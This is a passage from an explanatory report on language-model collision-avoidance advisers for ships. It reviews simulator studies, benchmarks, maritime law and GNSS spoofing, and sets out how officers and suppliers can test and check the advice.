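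The study took place in late 2020 in a bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The participants were 19 Swedish men, seven of them fourth-year students. None had a negative attitude to decision support beforehand. Each of the three scenarios involved three ships, all controlled by participants so that the ships could react to each other. The weather was calm and clear, and a run lasted about 25 minutes. Participants used AIM in some scenarios and only the usual instruments in others, and never repeated a scenario. Counting each navigator separately, there were 33 runs with AIM and 30 without.

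Before each run, the navigators wrote down which ship they would avoid first, what they would do, and what they expected the others to do. Weber and colleagues compared these plans with AIM's initial suggestions and with the recorded tracks of the ships. They could not classify every run, so the totals differ:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The navigator and AIM chose the same ship to avoid first | 44 of 56 |
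| The navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM's first suggestion | 40 of 55 |
| The navigator followed the original plan, exactly or with adjustments | 51 of 58 |
| The navigator predicted another ship's manoeuvre, at least roughly | 67 of 109 |
| AIM probably influenced the manoeuvre | 11 of 29 |

Some navigators may have agreed with AIM because they copied its suggestion. Weber and colleagues write in one place that the instructor switched AIM on after the navigators had recorded their plans, which would have prevented copying, but elsewhere they list AIM among the sources available for making those plans.

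The last row matters most for a decision reference. In those 11 cases, the ship's track matched AIM's suggestion but not the navigator's plan. When the tracks left room for doubt, the researchers watched recordings of how the navigator had used the tool. But navigators also changed their plans because other ships did something unexpected. Some changes could have matched AIM by chance, and there is no comparable count for the runs without AIM. The study gives reasonable evidence that a tool can influence navigators on the first day they use it, but it did not test whether the changes made the encounters safer.

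AIM's suggestions to different ships can conflict, as they did in the scenario off Halland, on Sweden's west coast. One ship was overtaking another 2.9 nautical miles away, with land to starboard, while a third ship approached head-on from 12.3 miles. AIM first suggested that the overtaking ship turn to port, away from land. It suggested that the oncoming ship turn to starboard, in line with Rule 14. Because the ships were facing each other, both turns led to the same side, and together they could have turned a head-on meeting into a crossing. Only one navigator had considered the turn to port.

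Language models that rely on DCPA and TCPA could cause the same problem, since both are also calculated as if the other ship will hold its course. Two ships using the same adviser do not automatically have a common plan.

In interviews, the navigators compared AIM to a co-pilot, an "option generator" and a "thought checker". They particularly liked a function that played a manoeuvre forward in time. They tolerated later disagreements if AIM's early advice had matched their own view, but quickly dismissed AIM if it had not, and some then called it potentially dangerous. Both reactions could mislead an officer, because early agreement or disagreement does not show whether later advice is right.

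Some suggestions also confused the navigators. Those on stand-on ships, whose duty was to keep their course and speed, did not understand why AIM displayed a manoeuvre at all. The manoeuvre was a last resort, to be used at least 15 minutes later if the other ships did nothing. Other navigators thought that a full circle was a normal option, because AIM had not labelled it as an emergency manoeuvre. Written advice could be clearer, because it can include an instruction to hold course and speed, and to turn only if the other ship has not acted by a stated time.

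### Late advice, hidden reasoning and extra work

Advice that comes very late works like an order. In one simulated encounter between three ships, Navigation-GPT produced its advice when a ship on the port side was 1,216 metres away and the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) was 3.7 minutes. It advised turning about 10 degrees to starboard, slowing from 8 knots to 6, and staying in close contact with the other ship. Once the system has taken its usual 15 seconds and the officer has read the text, only about three minutes remain before the closest approach.

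The text gives a closest passing distance (DCPA) of 0.12 nautical miles, but its positions and speeds give about 0.23 if the bearing is relative to the bow. On those figures, own ship was about to cross ahead of the target, and turning and slowing as advised would have reduced the passing distance to about 0.16 miles. The simulated ships did avoid a collision, and the true positions may have differed from the printed ones. But an officer could hardly have resolved the discrepancy in three minutes, and would have had to follow the advice without checking it or ignore it.

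The best reply is to give the advice earlier. In the Chalmers study, AIM made suggestions for encounters up to 24 minutes ahead, which leaves the officer plenty of time to check them. An adviser could also stop recommending headings once TCPA falls below a set limit, and show only the figures for each target. This approach works for ships that radar can track from far away. It works less well for sudden hazards, which are the main reason to use a language model, because the officer has little time to check the advice unless news of the hazard arrives early.

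An officer who has time can judge a manoeuvre without knowing how the model works, by checking whether the turn complies with the rules, leaves enough distance and keeps the ship in deep water. Without time for those checks, an officer who follows the advice takes responsibility for reasoning they cannot inspect, because a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The navigators at Chalmers could not inspect AIM's algorithms either, and they wanted to know how and why it made its suggestions.

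The adviser also adds to the many screens and alarms already on the bridge. One of the less experienced navigators objected to AIM as yet another separate system and said he would not focus on it. But the navigators found AIM very easy to use, and they expected to rely on it mostly in quiet traffic, to prepare and plan. In busy traffic they preferred the radar and the view from the window. This division is sensible, but it means AIM would help least when the officer is busiest. Weber and colleagues leave workload to future studies, so their results do not show whether AIM saved effort or added to it. They also report concerns about complacency and loss of skill.

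### Who is legally responsible

The international rules leave little doubt that responsibility stays with people. Rule 2 of the COLREGs, reproduced in Knowledge of Sea's *COLREG Rule No 02*, does not excuse the ship, its owner, the master or the crew from the consequences of breaking the rules or of neglecting a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or special circumstances. Following the software's recommendation is therefore unlikely to be much of a defence. The owner who installed the software can't simply pass the blame to the officer either. Rule 2 does not mention software suppliers, so whether they share the liability depends on other law.

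The second part of Rule 2 requires crews to consider all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships, which may require a departure from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. CustomsMobile's *Responsibility (Rule 2)* gives the US inland version of this part. A recommendation can cite the correct rule and still be wrong for the situation, and the officer has to recognise when this happens.

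Under STCW, the international convention on training and watchkeeping, the officer has primary responsibility for safe navigation. The wording that the Australian Maritime Safety Authority reproduces makes no exception for an officer who is following advice.

SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, gives the master additional protection. Regulation V/34-1, as quoted by shipinspection.eu, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else to prevent or restrict decisions that are, in the master's professional judgement, necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. A company policy that forced the master to follow the adviser would be hard to reconcile with this regulation.

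The newest text is the IMO's code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). The IMO expects a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

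A ship is probably not autonomous under the Code if an officer reads the advice and decides what to do. According to the Code's preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship autonomous. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on an advanced draft, gives the same interpretation and treats the replacement of crew functions as the defining feature of an autonomous ship.

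The definitions are less clear, though. The Code defines equipment as autonomous if it determines "control actions" without human intervention, and these actions include analysing information. The preamble also covers autonomous technology that augments the crew's work rather than replacing it. Read literally, this wording could include software that analyses traffic by itself and then advises an officer. The Code applies only when the authorities of the country where the ship is registered consider other rules impracticable or insufficient, so a company that plans to install an adviser should ask them whether the Code applies.

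Even where the Code does not apply, some of its provisions are useful for judging an adviser. Crew members should be able to understand and interpret the system's output, and have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. Action to avoid one collision should not create another intolerable risk. Under the Code, a human master also remains responsible in every mode of operation. Friedman points out that this requirement for human oversight is hard to reconcile with a definition of autonomy as working without human intervention.

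How people and automation should work together remains unsettled. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code. The committee postponed the subject to a later phase, when countries will gather experience with the voluntary version.

### What equipment approval covers

Advice shown on an approved ECDIS has not necessarily been approved itself. Weber and colleagues explain that ECDIS must meet a strict, detailed performance standard, which limits what manufacturers can add to it. Wärtsilä worked around this limit by placing AIM in a supplementary tab in a test version of its next ECDIS software. An officer could therefore see a suggested manoeuvre on the same equipment as the official chart and assume that both had passed the same tests.

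The MASS Code provides for surveys, certificates and testing of autonomous functions. It refers to existing standards on software quality, computer systems on ships and integrated navigation systems. Its chapter on navigation sets expectations for systems that navigate the ship autonomously or by remote control, but includes no test for written advice to an officer on board. A certificate for the software or the display doesn't by itself show that anyone has checked whether the recommended headings are safe.

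Before relying on a claim that the adviser is approved, the company should ask the supplier which standard applies and whether the certificate covers the manoeuvre advice itself. It should also ask which version of the language model the assessor tested. A supplier can replace the model without changing anything on the screen, and the new version may give different advice in the same encounter.

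## Testing the advice before it is used at sea

If a supplier has test results for the advice itself, the company still has to consider what kind of test produced them. Developers have used examination questions, descriptions of traffic, simulated encounters, reviews by captains and, in at least one case, a trip on the water. Tests that more closely resemble a real watch usually cover fewer cases.

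### Examination questions

Written examinations are inexpensive and easy to mark. In 2024, researchers tested a wide range of language models, including some from OpenAI, Baidu and Tsinghua University, on more than 1,500 theory questions for officers of the watch. Only GPT-4o passed, scoring 86 percent.

That score still means more than 200 wrong answers, and some mistakes are more dangerous than others. Failing to recall the lights of a rarely seen type of vessel is less dangerous than confusing the give-way ship with the stand-on ship, but each mistake loses one mark. A human candidate also has to serve time at sea and show practical skill, so the examination is never the only evidence of competence. Practice questions also circulate widely, and some may have been in a model's training data.

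A test question may also state facts that an adviser on a ship has to establish from the traffic data, such as that two power-driven ships are crossing in good visibility.

The closest result for models released in 2026 is about cargo. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about carrying dangerous goods by sea. The questions came from proprietary material, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored higher than human practitioners, who scored 83.8 percent. But all 13 models were weakest at recalling the text of the regulations and at deciding where to stow dangerous cargo and what to keep away from it.

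Questions about stowing cargo and encounters with two or three other ships often require applying several provisions at once. Thomas and colleagues warn that a model with a good average score can fail systematically where errors do the most harm. This is a good reason to report results for collision advice separately for each type of encounter.

### Described traffic and pictures of charts

A described traffic situation is harder than an examination question because the model has to work out how the ships are meeting. Researchers in Sweden turned to this kind of test after disappointing results with conventional software. In *COLREG 2*, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) found severe limitations in the collision-avoidance algorithms they evaluated, and doubted that suitable ones would appear soon. They also warned that the effects of tuning an algorithm for a particular ship and voyage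 are basically unknown without in-depth understanding and testing.

In *COLREG 3*, Sanchez Heres, Weber and colleagues (2024) then explored whether models such as GPT-4 could help, because they can interpret complicated texts and, to some extent, reason about them. According to Agyei and colleagues, this pre-study found potential benefits but also a need to retrain the models. It used fixed scenes and did not simulate how the ships moved afterwards.

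The pre-study probably used MO-RISE's *NAVigation REASoning dataset*. A program generates traffic situations and turns them into multiple-choice questions. Some ask only whether another ship is to port or starboard, whether it is approaching, or whether it will cross ahead or astern. Others ask for the type of encounter, the stand-on ship, the rule a proposed manoeuvre would break, or the safest of several solutions. The dataset's instructions list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and two small Mistral models but give no scores.

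Dividing the task like this helps locate a fault. In the Navigation-GPT experiments, for instance, DeepSeek placed a port-side ship to starboard, so the advice went wrong before the model had applied any rule. A simple port-or-starboard question would expose this error. The program can also generate as many situations with known answers as a tester wants.

However, MO-RISE lists several points that the questions do not yet cover, including whether a manoeuvre is timely, whether other ships would notice it, and whether it allows for uncertainty and for how the ships handle. Rule 8 is largely about the first two. A model could name the right rule and the right side every time and still recommend the turn far too late.

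Video can show movement. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) contains 3,029 videos of waterways and 3,673 questions, which range from recognising objects to reasoning with the navigation rules.

Chart reading needs a separate test. *ENC-Bench* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 20,490 questions about 840 official American charts. On the tasks with fixed answer options, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 47.9 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for guessing.

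In one of these tasks, which is directly relevant to advice to turn, the model had to judge whether a ship of a given draught, such as 25 feet, could safely pass through a marked area. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best model was right 65.7 percent of the time and GPT-4o 45.4 percent. On the most detailed charts in the set, the ten models averaged 51 percent.

Cheng and colleagues also examined 200 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers. They attributed 35 percent to misreading the picture, such as mistaking a latitude of 60 degrees for 59, and 38 percent to faulty reasoning, often about features the model had recognised correctly. Sending the depths as text should therefore remove many of the errors, but probably not all.

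### Simulated encounters

In all the tests so far, the model's answer doesn't change the situation. In a simulation the ships move, so the model has to deal with the consequences of a bad turn.

The usual benchmark is the Imazu scenarios, a set of 22 encounters. Four involve one target ship, seven involve two and eleven involve three. Many developers use them, which makes systems easier to compare, although they often change the details. For CORALL, Agyei and colleagues adjusted the starting positions so that the ships would pass at almost zero distance if nobody acted. Own ship made 25 knots and the targets made 10.

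CORALL completed all 22 scenarios without a collision, but the conditions were favourable, with open water, idealised sensor data and predictable targets. Agyei and colleagues designed the system for Rules 8 and 13 to 17, so the scenarios did not test whether it could recognise when fog brings Rule 19 into force.

Another result from the same paper is more relevant to an officer who reads the advice. For the head-on encounter and one encounter with three targets, the researchers measured how often the model's individual decisions were correct. They compared the full system with seven altered versions:

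| Version | Correct, head-on | Correct, three targets |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Five versions with parts of the risk score removed | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Shorter prompt | 88.3% | 80.0% |
| Different method of choosing which ship to deal with first | 88.3% | 75.0% |

All these percentages fit whole numbers out of 60, which suggests that each comes from 60 decisions. If so, the full system made two wrong decisions in the head-on encounter and nine in the encounter with three targets.

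Wrong decisions did not necessarily cause a collision in the simulation, because the next answer could correct them and the control layer ignored answers about distant targets. An officer has neither protection, and one who read a single recommendation at a random moment in the three-target encounter would have had about a one-in-seven chance of getting a wrong answer.

The paper does not define a correct decision, and one decision it presents as correct is the starboard turn for a ship that had already passed. Agyei and colleagues treat 80 percent as the threshold for acceptable accuracy but give no reason for that figure.

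Removing parts of the risk score made no difference in the head-on encounter. The researchers suggest that the model compensated by using the remaining information. A simpler explanation may be that a turn to starboard is the right answer for much of a head-on encounter, so a program that always gave this answer might score almost as well. In the three-target encounter, the gap between 85 and 80 percent would be only three decisions out of 60, too few to establish that the full risk score helps.

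Avoiding a collision is also a low standard. In Navigation-GPT's first head-on test, the ships passed about 296 metres apart, less than the tanker's length of 304.8 metres. Under CORALL's risk score, that distance would count as fully dangerous.

The manoeuvre also came late. Navigation-GPT made its decision 120 seconds into the run, and Ma and colleagues report that it had avoided the collision by the 280-second mark, less than three minutes later. Ships in Norwegian waters typically allow 18 to 20 minutes. The researchers describe the conditions as an emergency, and the target ship did not make the turn that Rule 14 requires, which partly excuses the narrow margin. But they also describe the system's strategy in the head-on tests as cautious.

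In another run the ships came even closer when a target overtook own ship on the starboard side and did not keep clear. The text that Navigation-GPT generated during the run gives their distance apart as 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) and their predicted closest approach as 0.039 nautical miles (72 metres). Ma and colleagues count the run as a success because own ship turned away and there was no collision. A better test would set a minimum passing distance in advance, suited to the size of the ships and the waters, and count anything closer as a failure.

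A single run of each encounter does not show how much a model's answers vary, so Silwal and Dubey (2025) ran ten trials per condition in *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*. They tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in five encounters, each involving several ships, with prompts at three levels of detail. If each combination of encounter and prompt counts as a condition, that makes 150 runs per model. They measured the collision rate, the distance travelled and compliance with the rules.

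ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's performance depended on how clear the prompt was. All three had some difficulty following the rules. A model can break a rule and still avoid a collision in a simulation, for example by turning to port in a head-on meeting with a ship that holds its course. At sea, the other ship would probably turn to starboard, towards the same side.

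Silwal (2026) continued this work in *Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for COLREGs-Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel Navigation* and found that instructions alone, without worked examples, were not enough for reliable navigation. Adding information about how the encounter had developed made the decisions better and more consistent. A system that combined a language model with a rule-based check navigated complex scenarios while complying with COLREGs. Because these additions change the results, testing the language model alone is a poor guide to how the system installed on a ship would perform.

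### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each run has the same probability p of failing and that the runs are independent of one another. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record unlikely. To find the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

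This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. When n is large, it is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Example | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One trip on the water | 95% |
| 10 | Ten trials of one encounter with the same prompt | 26% |
| 22 | Each Imazu scenario once | 13% |
| 500 | 500 pieces of advice, all acceptable to the reviewers | 0.6% |
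| 2,995 | A large simulation campaign | 0.1% |

After 22 successes, the system could still fail in about one encounter in eight. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs if none fails, or about 4,700 if one does.

The Imazu scenarios are not a random sample of traffic, so the 13 percent is only a guide to how little 22 runs can establish. The true failure rate at sea could be lower, because many real encounters are simpler, or higher, because the scenarios leave out fog, shallow water and faulty data.

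Repeating one encounter 3,000 times would provide far less information than testing 3,000 different encounters, because CORALL runs its language model at a "temperature" of 0.1, a setting that makes the model give much the same answer to the same prompt each time. The 60 decisions behind each CORALL percentage may have the same weakness, particularly if they come from successive moments in one run.

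### Judgements by people, and a trip on the water

A random sample gives a better estimate of how often the advice is wrong. Ma and colleagues drew 500 of Navigation-GPT's outputs at random from their test data and asked experienced captains whether the advice was reasonable. If the captains had accepted all 500, that would have been good evidence that the advice is unreasonable in fewer than 1 in 100 similar cases. But the paper doesn't report the captains' verdict, how many captains there were, or how often they disagreed.

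If the captains who refined the training data also judged the outputs, they may have favoured advice that resembled their own. The data came from one stretch of coastal water, so even a good score would have applied mainly to similar traffic.

Agyei and colleagues say that they did not check CORALL's manoeuvres against the judgement of expert mariners, and that its course changes may not match the way experienced mariners apply the rules. Ma and colleagues describe Navigation-GPT as comparable to humans in encounters with three or more ships, but they did not test human officers in the same encounters.

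Christensen and colleagues ran a more informative test of Semantic Lookout, the camera system for small vessels. They compared its choices in 40 harbour scenes with human judgements and with simple strategies such as staying in place, holding course or keeping to starboard. The system did better than the simple strategies, so its score is less likely to be due merely to easy scenes. The researchers asked the model three times about each scene and used the majority answer, so a version that asks only once could do worse.

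The system was also tried on the water in a harbour, where the alert, the chosen manoeuvre and the handover to a human operator worked together. A trial like this can reveal a bad connection between the parts or a display that is hard to read in daylight, but it cannot show how often the advice is wrong.

None of these tests measured what officers on a bridge do with written advice. A test of this could use the design of the Chalmers study of AIM, in which navigators handled traffic both with and without the tool. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of written advice from a language model.

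There also appear to be no published results on how the leading models of late 2026 apply the collision rules. Most of the results above come from models of 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The newer models probably do better on examination questions and confuse port and starboard less often, but nobody will know how well they handle fog or contradictory sensor data until they are tested on it. The older models' failures and CORALL's 22 successes with GPT-4.1 nano are equally weak evidence of how a newer model would perform.

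### A specification for an adequate test

The supplier should first fix the version of everything that affects the advice, including the language model, the prompt, the software that calculates DCPA and TCPA, and any program that checks the answer. If any of these changes, the supplier should repeat the test. Thomas and colleagues designed their dangerous-goods test to be repeated in this way. Some test encounters should be kept secret from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the prompt until the system passed.

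The Imazu scenarios are a reasonable start, and researchers have already extended them to 54. Software should then generate many more encounters with different positions, speeds and types of ship. The test also needs five conditions that the published simulations omit or barely cover:

| Condition | How to create it | What good advice does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted visibility | Run the same encounter in clear weather and in fog, with identical radar data | Applies Rule 19 in fog and does not treat own ship as the stand-on ship |
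| Ships that break the rules | Make a give-way ship hold its course, or a head-on ship turn to port | Changes in time, without making the situation worse |
| False sensor data | Shift an AIS position, freeze a target's data for a minute, or mislabel a relative bearing as a true one | Points out the contradiction and does not recommend a heading based on the false value |
| Shallow water | Put a sandbank on the side to which own ship would normally turn | Recommends another safe course, a lower speed or a stop |
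| Reworded inputs | Give the same facts in a different order, in other units or in other words | Recommends the same action |

Pairs of runs that differ only in visibility, one in clear weather and one in fog, are especially useful. If the rules require different advice in fog but the system gives the same advice in both runs, it probably did not take visibility into account. A system with no input for visibility should prompt the officer for it.

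Target ships in published simulations usually hold their course, so some of them fail to give way. Navigation-GPT dealt with one such ship in a crossing from port. Own ship held its course for the first 300 seconds. At 355 seconds the system determined that the other ship's action alone would not be enough to avoid a collision, and own ship then turned to starboard. A target that suddenly turns the wrong way is a harder test, because advice that was right when the model started writing may be wrong by the time the officer reads it.

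The adviser can detect false data only if another source contradicts it. If AIS reports a ship a mile from its radar echo, the adviser should flag the difference. If the adviser receives only AIS data, even a perfect language model may be unable to detect the error. The test should include this case too and count the bad advice as a failure of the whole system, because the officer would still receive it.

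Thomas and colleagues point out that a language model can give materially different answers to questions that mean the same thing, so rewording matters. The danger is greater for radio warnings and questions that officers type themselves than for traffic data that software writes in fixed phrases.

*Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* provides a useful pattern for marking the advice. Students using the training system identify the ship that presents a risk, then report the distance and time at the closest point of approach and the resulting risk of collision. A test of an adviser could mark these items separately and add marks for the rule, the manoeuvre and its timing. Software can check the ship and the numbers in every run. It can also check the ships' tracks against several of the rules, which researchers have translated into formulas for this purpose.

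Experienced officers should judge the rest, at least in a random sample of runs and in every run where the ships passed too close. Two or more of them should mark each case independently. They should see the traffic as it was when the advice appeared, but not how the encounter ended, because a lucky outcome can make bad advice look good.

The sample should also contain recommendations written by human officers for the same encounters, in the same format, so that the markers don't know which come from the adviser. If the markers reject 4 percent of the human recommendations and 5 percent of the adviser's, the adviser looks much better than the 5 percent alone would suggest. The comparison should include a program that always recommends a turn to starboard. If the adviser hardly beats this program, it has learned little about the encounters in the test.

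Each condition needs enough runs of its own. If a test has 3,000 successful runs but only 100 of them were in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be almost 3 percent. To claim fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 runs in fog, testers would need about 3,000 different runs in fog.

This amount of testing is manageable if most of the runs test a single recommendation. Navigation-GPT could produce 3,000 recommendations in twelve and a half hours, at 15 seconds each. Complete simulated encounters take longer, and officers in a bridge simulator can work through only a small number. The supplier should therefore run the large tests first, then use the time with officers for the encounters in which the adviser did worst and some ordinary ones for comparison.

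## Checking one recommendation on watch

Even an adviser that has done well in tests will sometimes be wrong, and the officer cannot tell from its failure rate whether the current recommendation is wrong. The officer can only find out by comparing the advice with other information, which should come from a separate source because advice based on a false AIS position will agree with that position.

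### Seven steps

This sequence is for checking a recommendation to change course or speed when the officer has a working radar tracker and at least a few minutes to spare.

1. Form your own view before you read the advice. Decide which ship matters most, whether there is a risk of collision, which ship must keep clear and which way you would turn.
2. Find every ship in the advice on the radar, then through the window. Check its distance, its side and the way it is pointing. Then look for ships that the advice leaves out.
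3. Compare DCPA and TCPA with the radar tracker's own values. If they disagree, don't use any number in the text until you know why.
4. Confirm the side and the rule. A relative bearing below 180 degrees is to starboard, and one above 180 is to port. The new heading must also lie on the side named in the advice.
5. Look for other ships and shallow water on the new course. The radar's trial function covers the ships it is tracking, and the chart covers the depths.
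6. Work out how long the advised turn will still give a safe passing distance. This is the time you have left, and it is shorter than TCPA.
7. Act, then watch the result. Make the turn large enough for the other ship to notice, and keep checking until that ship is past and clear.

If the advice fails a step and the reason isn't obvious, the officer should set it aside, act on their own judgement and call the master if in doubt.

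The first step need not take extra time, because the officer can do it while the model is working. Telling the look-out the intended manoeuvre helps the officer notice later if the advice has changed it. If the officer's plan and the model's advice differ, one of them fails to account for something, and the remaining steps may show which.

The second step can expose a ship that doesn't exist. INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, describes an attempt to force a vessel into Iranian waters by making it avoid a fake AIS target that moved like a real ship. The crew recognised the target as fake because the radar showed no echo there and they saw nothing through binoculars. A language model with only the AIS data could have written a correctly reasoned recommendation to avoid the fake ship.

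An officer can also check the numbers in the advice by watching what happens. In Ma and colleagues' Navigation-GPT run with an overtaking ship, one text gives the ship's distance as 0.43 nautical miles and the TCPA as 6.6 minutes. A later text gives 0.1 miles and 7.4 minutes. Those later figures would mean the ships were closing at less than one knot, yet they had just come a third of a mile closer in under three minutes. Own ship was turning, which changes TCPA, but an officer who had watched the distance fall would hardly have believed the 7.4 minutes.

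### A head-on meeting with less time than the text gives

The training record behind the advice to turn right onto 294 degrees gives a TCPA of 11.1 minutes, but the formulas give 9.4. Own ship is heading 269.6 degrees at 4.2 knots. The target is 1.47 nautical miles away, slightly to port, on an almost opposite course at 5.2 knots.

An officer can catch the error without a calculator. The closing speed is nearly the sum of the two speeds, 9.4 knots. In six minutes, a tenth of an hour, the ships close by 0.94 miles, so they need a little over nine minutes to close 1.47 miles. The 11.1-minute figure would be right only if the ships were closing at 8 knots.

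The next table shows how far apart the ships pass depending on when own ship turns. It assumes that own ship turns instantly without losing speed and that the target holds its course and speed.

| Own ship's action | DCPA in nautical miles | DCPA in metres |
|---|---|---|
| No turn | 0.09 | 170 |
| Turn to 294° at once | 0.37 | 680 |
| Turn to 294° after 3 minutes | 0.28 | 510 |
| Turn to 294° after 6 minutes | 0.19 | 350 |
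| Turn to 305° after 3 minutes | 0.36 | 660 |

Each minute of delay reduces the passing distance by about 55 metres, because on the new heading own ship moves away from its old track at 4.2 × sin 24.4°, or 1.7 knots. A real turn also takes time, and a one-minute turn reduces the distance about as much as half a minute's delay. If the target also turns to starboard, as Rule 14 requires, the ships will pass further apart than the table shows.

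The rate of 55 metres a minute also gives the deadline for step 6. If the master wants the ships to pass at least 0.3 miles apart, own ship has to turn to 294 degrees within 2.2 minutes of the measurement, although the closest point is still more than seven minutes away. Navigation-GPT would take 15 seconds of that time, and DeepSeek 58 seconds. An officer who misses the deadline can still pass at a safe distance, but has to turn further. After three minutes, turning to 305 degrees gives almost the passing distance that 294 would have given at the start.

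The wrong TCPA is most harmful to an officer who plans to act at a set time before the closest point. An officer who trusts the text and wants to turn six minutes before that point will turn when only 4.3 minutes remain. The ships then pass 0.21 miles apart instead of 0.27.

According to the record, the target is also on the left side of a channel. An immediate turn to 294 degrees would put own ship about 500 metres to the right of its old track by the closest point of approach. The record doesn't include the channel's depth or width, so there may not be enough deep water there. A turn of that size may also be unnecessary. Without it, the ships would pass port to port at about 170 metres, which might be acceptable in a narrow channel but is far too close in open water.

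This recommendation therefore gives the right direction of turn and the right rule but the wrong time, and the officer still has to check the depth. They can accept the turn to starboard, ignore the 11.1 minutes, and use the radar and the chart to decide how far to turn.

### A ship that has already passed

Agyei and colleagues print a prompt from CORALL's head-on test that gives a TCPA of −9.24 seconds, a DCPA of 0.26 nautical miles and a range of 0.33 miles. In reply, the model cites Rule 14, orders a turn to starboard and adds "immediate action required".

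The minus sign means that the ships have already passed their closest point, so the officer can reject the advice once the radar confirms that the distance is growing. The turn no longer helps to avoid this target and could bring own ship into the path of another. The prompt's relative bearing of 180 degrees also doesn't show which side the target passed on. If it passed to starboard, the advised turn would be towards it.

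The three numbers also contradict one another. At the closest point, the line between the ships is at right angles to their relative motion. The range, DCPA and the distance moved since the closest point therefore form a right-angled triangle, which gives:

relative speed = √(range² − DCPA²) / |TCPA|

With a range of 0.33 miles and a DCPA of 0.26, the ships would move 0.20 miles relative to each other before their closest approach. To cover that in 9.24 seconds, they would need a relative speed of 79 knots. Own ship made 25 knots in this test and the target 10, so their relative speed can't have been more than 35. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values give 73 knots. At least one of the range, DCPA and time must be wrong, but the text alone doesn't show which.

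An error can also make the situation look less urgent than it is. In another of CORALL's printed examples, own ship is overtaking a target at a range of 0.48 miles, with a DCPA of 0.3 miles and a TCPA of 182.4 seconds. These figures imply a relative speed of 7.4 knots, but two ships making 25 and 10 knots have a relative speed of at least 15 knots. If they were still making those speeds and the range and DCPA are right, the closest point was at most about 90 seconds away, half the printed TCPA.

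Officers should not have to calculate square roots on watch, but software could run this test on every recommendation and withhold those that fail. The test catches only gross errors. The 11.1 minutes in the previous example would pass, because the implied relative speed of 8 knots lies between the difference and the sum of the two ships' speeds.

CORALL's risk score may have contributed to the bad advice, because it gives a ship that passed nine seconds ago the full score for time. For these figures the formula gives a risk of 0.64 (the prompt has 0.71). Without the score for time, the risk would be 0.31. The paper prints two slightly different versions of the formula, and one gives the full score for time even to a ship that passed an hour ago.

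### False satellite positions

A radar tracker can expose errors like those in the two examples. False satellite positions are harder to detect because they can affect several screens at once.

On 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding while passing through the Great Barrier Reef with a pilot on board. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024), one of the ship's three GPS units had begun to give wrong positions, and neither the pilot nor the crew knew. gCaptain's *Near grounding incident in Great Barrier Reef attributed to GPS malfunction* adds that the false position appeared on the ECDIS, the radars and the AIS. An officer who compared these displays would have found that they agreed, and written advice based on the same position would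 have agreed with them too.

The likely cause was a faulty antenna, but deliberate interference can produce the same kind of error. *GNSS Interference in Maritime*, from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, distinguishes two forms. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver can't find a position. Spoofing feeds the receiver false signals, so it reports a wrong position that looks genuine. Spoofing is probably worse for written advice, because software can easily detect a missing position but may accept a false one.

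Interference is common enough that officers should expect it in some waters. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) reports that it affected about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes a much broader study by Georgia Tech. Interference also occurs far from any war. Haley and Goward's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching Long Beach.

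The number of accidents caused by interference is less certain. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites several analyses that attribute the grounding to spoofing, but the ship's owner has not publicly confirmed this. GeoGarage (2026) also links interference to the collision between the tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle in June 2025. But the UAE's energy ministry thought one of the ships had probably misjudged its navigation, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*.

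The effect on advice depends on how the software locates the target. Radar measures distance and direction from own ship directly, so a false satellite position doesn't move the echo relative to own ship. Software that relies on AIS subtracts own ship's satellite position from the position the target broadcasts, so an error in either one affects the result. If own ship's satellite position in the 294-degree example is 0.3 miles too far north, the calculated DCPA rises from 0.09 to 0.39 miles, and a language model might advise no turn.

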